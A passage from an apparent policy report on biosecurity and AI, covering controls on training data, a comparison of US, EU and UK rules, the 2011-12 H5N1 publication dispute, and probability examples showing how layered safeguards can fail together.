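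Restricting data could slow research on medicines, especially at institutions that cannot easily prove their credentials. The case for restriction is strongest for sensitive data that nobody has yet collected, because a funder can set the terms of access before any copies exist. It is weaker for data that has been public for years. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, researchers counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools they examined closely, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. A tool's openness did not correlate with its potential for misuse, so developers do not seem to base decisions about openness on risk.

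None of the three jurisdictions appears to have a binding law that limits training data for this reason. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the American research policy does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy does apply if a scientist proposes to make a dangerous agent designed by a computer. The White House also plans a group to monitor AI in biology.

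At the end of 2026, the position was roughly as follows:

| Control | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding dangerous agents | Binding law | Binding safety and export rules; licensing mostly national | Binding law |
| DNA screening | Condition of federal funding, in full effect from October 2027; wider bills pending | Proposed law | Voluntary guidance |
| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous | Condition of federal funding | Binding safety rules; funders' conditions on misuse | Binding safety rules; funders' conditions on misuse |
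| Biological training data | Proposals | No specific law | No specific law |

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known dispute over publishing dangerous biological research began in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely passed from person to person but had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*.

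In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The argument for withholding the details was that a contagious virus could kill far more people than an attacker could reach directly, and that nobody can take back a method once it is published. A delay would at least give governments time to prepare.

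Supporters of openness replied that public health laboratories needed the details to recognise similar changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check the results and develop vaccines. Countries that had supplied virus samples also expected to share in what researchers learned. Critics doubted that laboratories in the places most at risk could analyse samples fast enough to give useful warning.

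The board's recommendation also came late, after Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in September and many people had seen the manuscripts. There was also no workable way to give the full papers only to the scientists and officials who needed them. Partly for that reason, a WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay.

In March, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, so one binding control applied to publication. Influenza researchers had meanwhile begun a voluntary pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

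No known attack has followed, but attacks with contagious agents are so rare that the absence of one is weak evidence that publication was safe. The more useful lesson is that review should come earlier, because by the time the board intervened, the work was finished and the results had begun to circulate. A funder who reviews an experiment before it starts can change it, decline to pay for it, or agree in advance who will see the details.

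The new American policy focuses mainly on that earlier stage. It requires scientists to plan for risks from information before potentially dangerous work begins, but only suggests that journals consider stricter review of the resulting manuscripts.

### Withholding findings from a reader with AI

Withholding a detail protects people only if a reader can't find it elsewhere or work it out, and AI makes it easier to do either. The trial by Zhang and colleagues suggested that AI helps novices partly by finding the right source. A model may also combine findings from separate papers that each seemed safe to publish.

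AI could make withholding a single finding more useful to defenders. Suppose a project needs five published findings, and an unaided reader has a 50 per cent chance of locating and understanding each one. The chance of getting all five is about 3 per cent (0.5 to the fifth power). If AI raises the chance for each finding to 90 per cent, the chance of getting all five rises to 59 per cent. But if scientists had withheld one of the five, and a reader with AI had only a 10 per cent chance of working it out, the chance of getting all five would be less than 7 per cent.

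Withholding a finding would lose most of its benefit if a model could work the finding out almost as easily as look it up. This is more likely for a method that any specialist would think of than for a surprising measurement, which may require an experiment. Tests in which models predict unpublished results, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, could help editors judge how long withholding a finding would protect it.

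Editors also need to consider who loses access. Publishing details that help doctors recognise an outbreak is more useful than publishing details that only make an experiment easier to repeat. It is still reasonable to withhold the second kind and share it only with verified researchers, but this would require a system for restricted sharing, which nobody had in 2012, and rules that don't exclude scientists in poorer countries.

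### Barriers that may fail together

Because every control has weaknesses, many experts recommend several at once. Owens reports that the RAND study proposes nine measures to limit access to information and materials, detect misuse and deter attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises its recommendations for the United States around prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Chan and colleagues call for "defense-in-depth", in which no single safeguard has to be enough.

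Suppose an attacker must get past three barriers, each of which stops half of all attempts. If the barriers are independent, only one attempt in eight gets past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent).

| What happens | Share stopped by each barrier | Share that gets past all three |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% |
| An advance weakens one barrier | 25%, 50%, 50% | 19% |
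| The same advance weakens all three | 25%, 25%, 25% | 42% |

An advance that helps attackers past every barrier is much worse than one that helps with a single barrier. If the share getting past each of three barriers rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the share getting past all three would more than triple, but someone who tested only one barrier would see a rise of just half. Greater general intelligence might help with every barrier, and so might a capable AI adviser.

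Multiplying the pass rates for each barrier can give the wrong answer even without any advance. Suppose there are three barriers, and half of attackers are skilful and get past each one 90 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 10 per cent of the time. Taken alone, each barrier would stop half of all attempts. But 36.5 per cent would get past all three, nearly three times the 12.5 per cent found by multiplying, because most attackers who pass the first barrier are skilful and so likely to pass the others. If AI made everyone as skilful as the better half, 73 per cent would get past all three.

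Layers are still worth having, since the third barrier prevents some attacks in all of these cases. But a government can't just multiply their separate success rates, and it should prefer barriers that depend on different things. A model's safeguards and a DNA company's customer checks may both rely on the same university affiliation, so one dishonest employee could pass both. A check on the DNA sequence doesn't depend on who the customer is, so it would add more protection than another check on credentials.

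Testing the barriers together would show more than testing each alone. Evaluators could give the same authorised teams a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project and record how often teams that passed one check also passed the next. They should keep the details secret but could publish the share of teams that passed every check, and whether it was close to the product of the separate pass rates.

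The RAND study also counts public health preparedness as a deterrent. Hospitals and disease monitoring may still work after every earlier barrier has failed, because they don't depend on how an attacker obtained a pathogen. But an attacker capable enough to alter a pathogen might make it harder to detect or treat.
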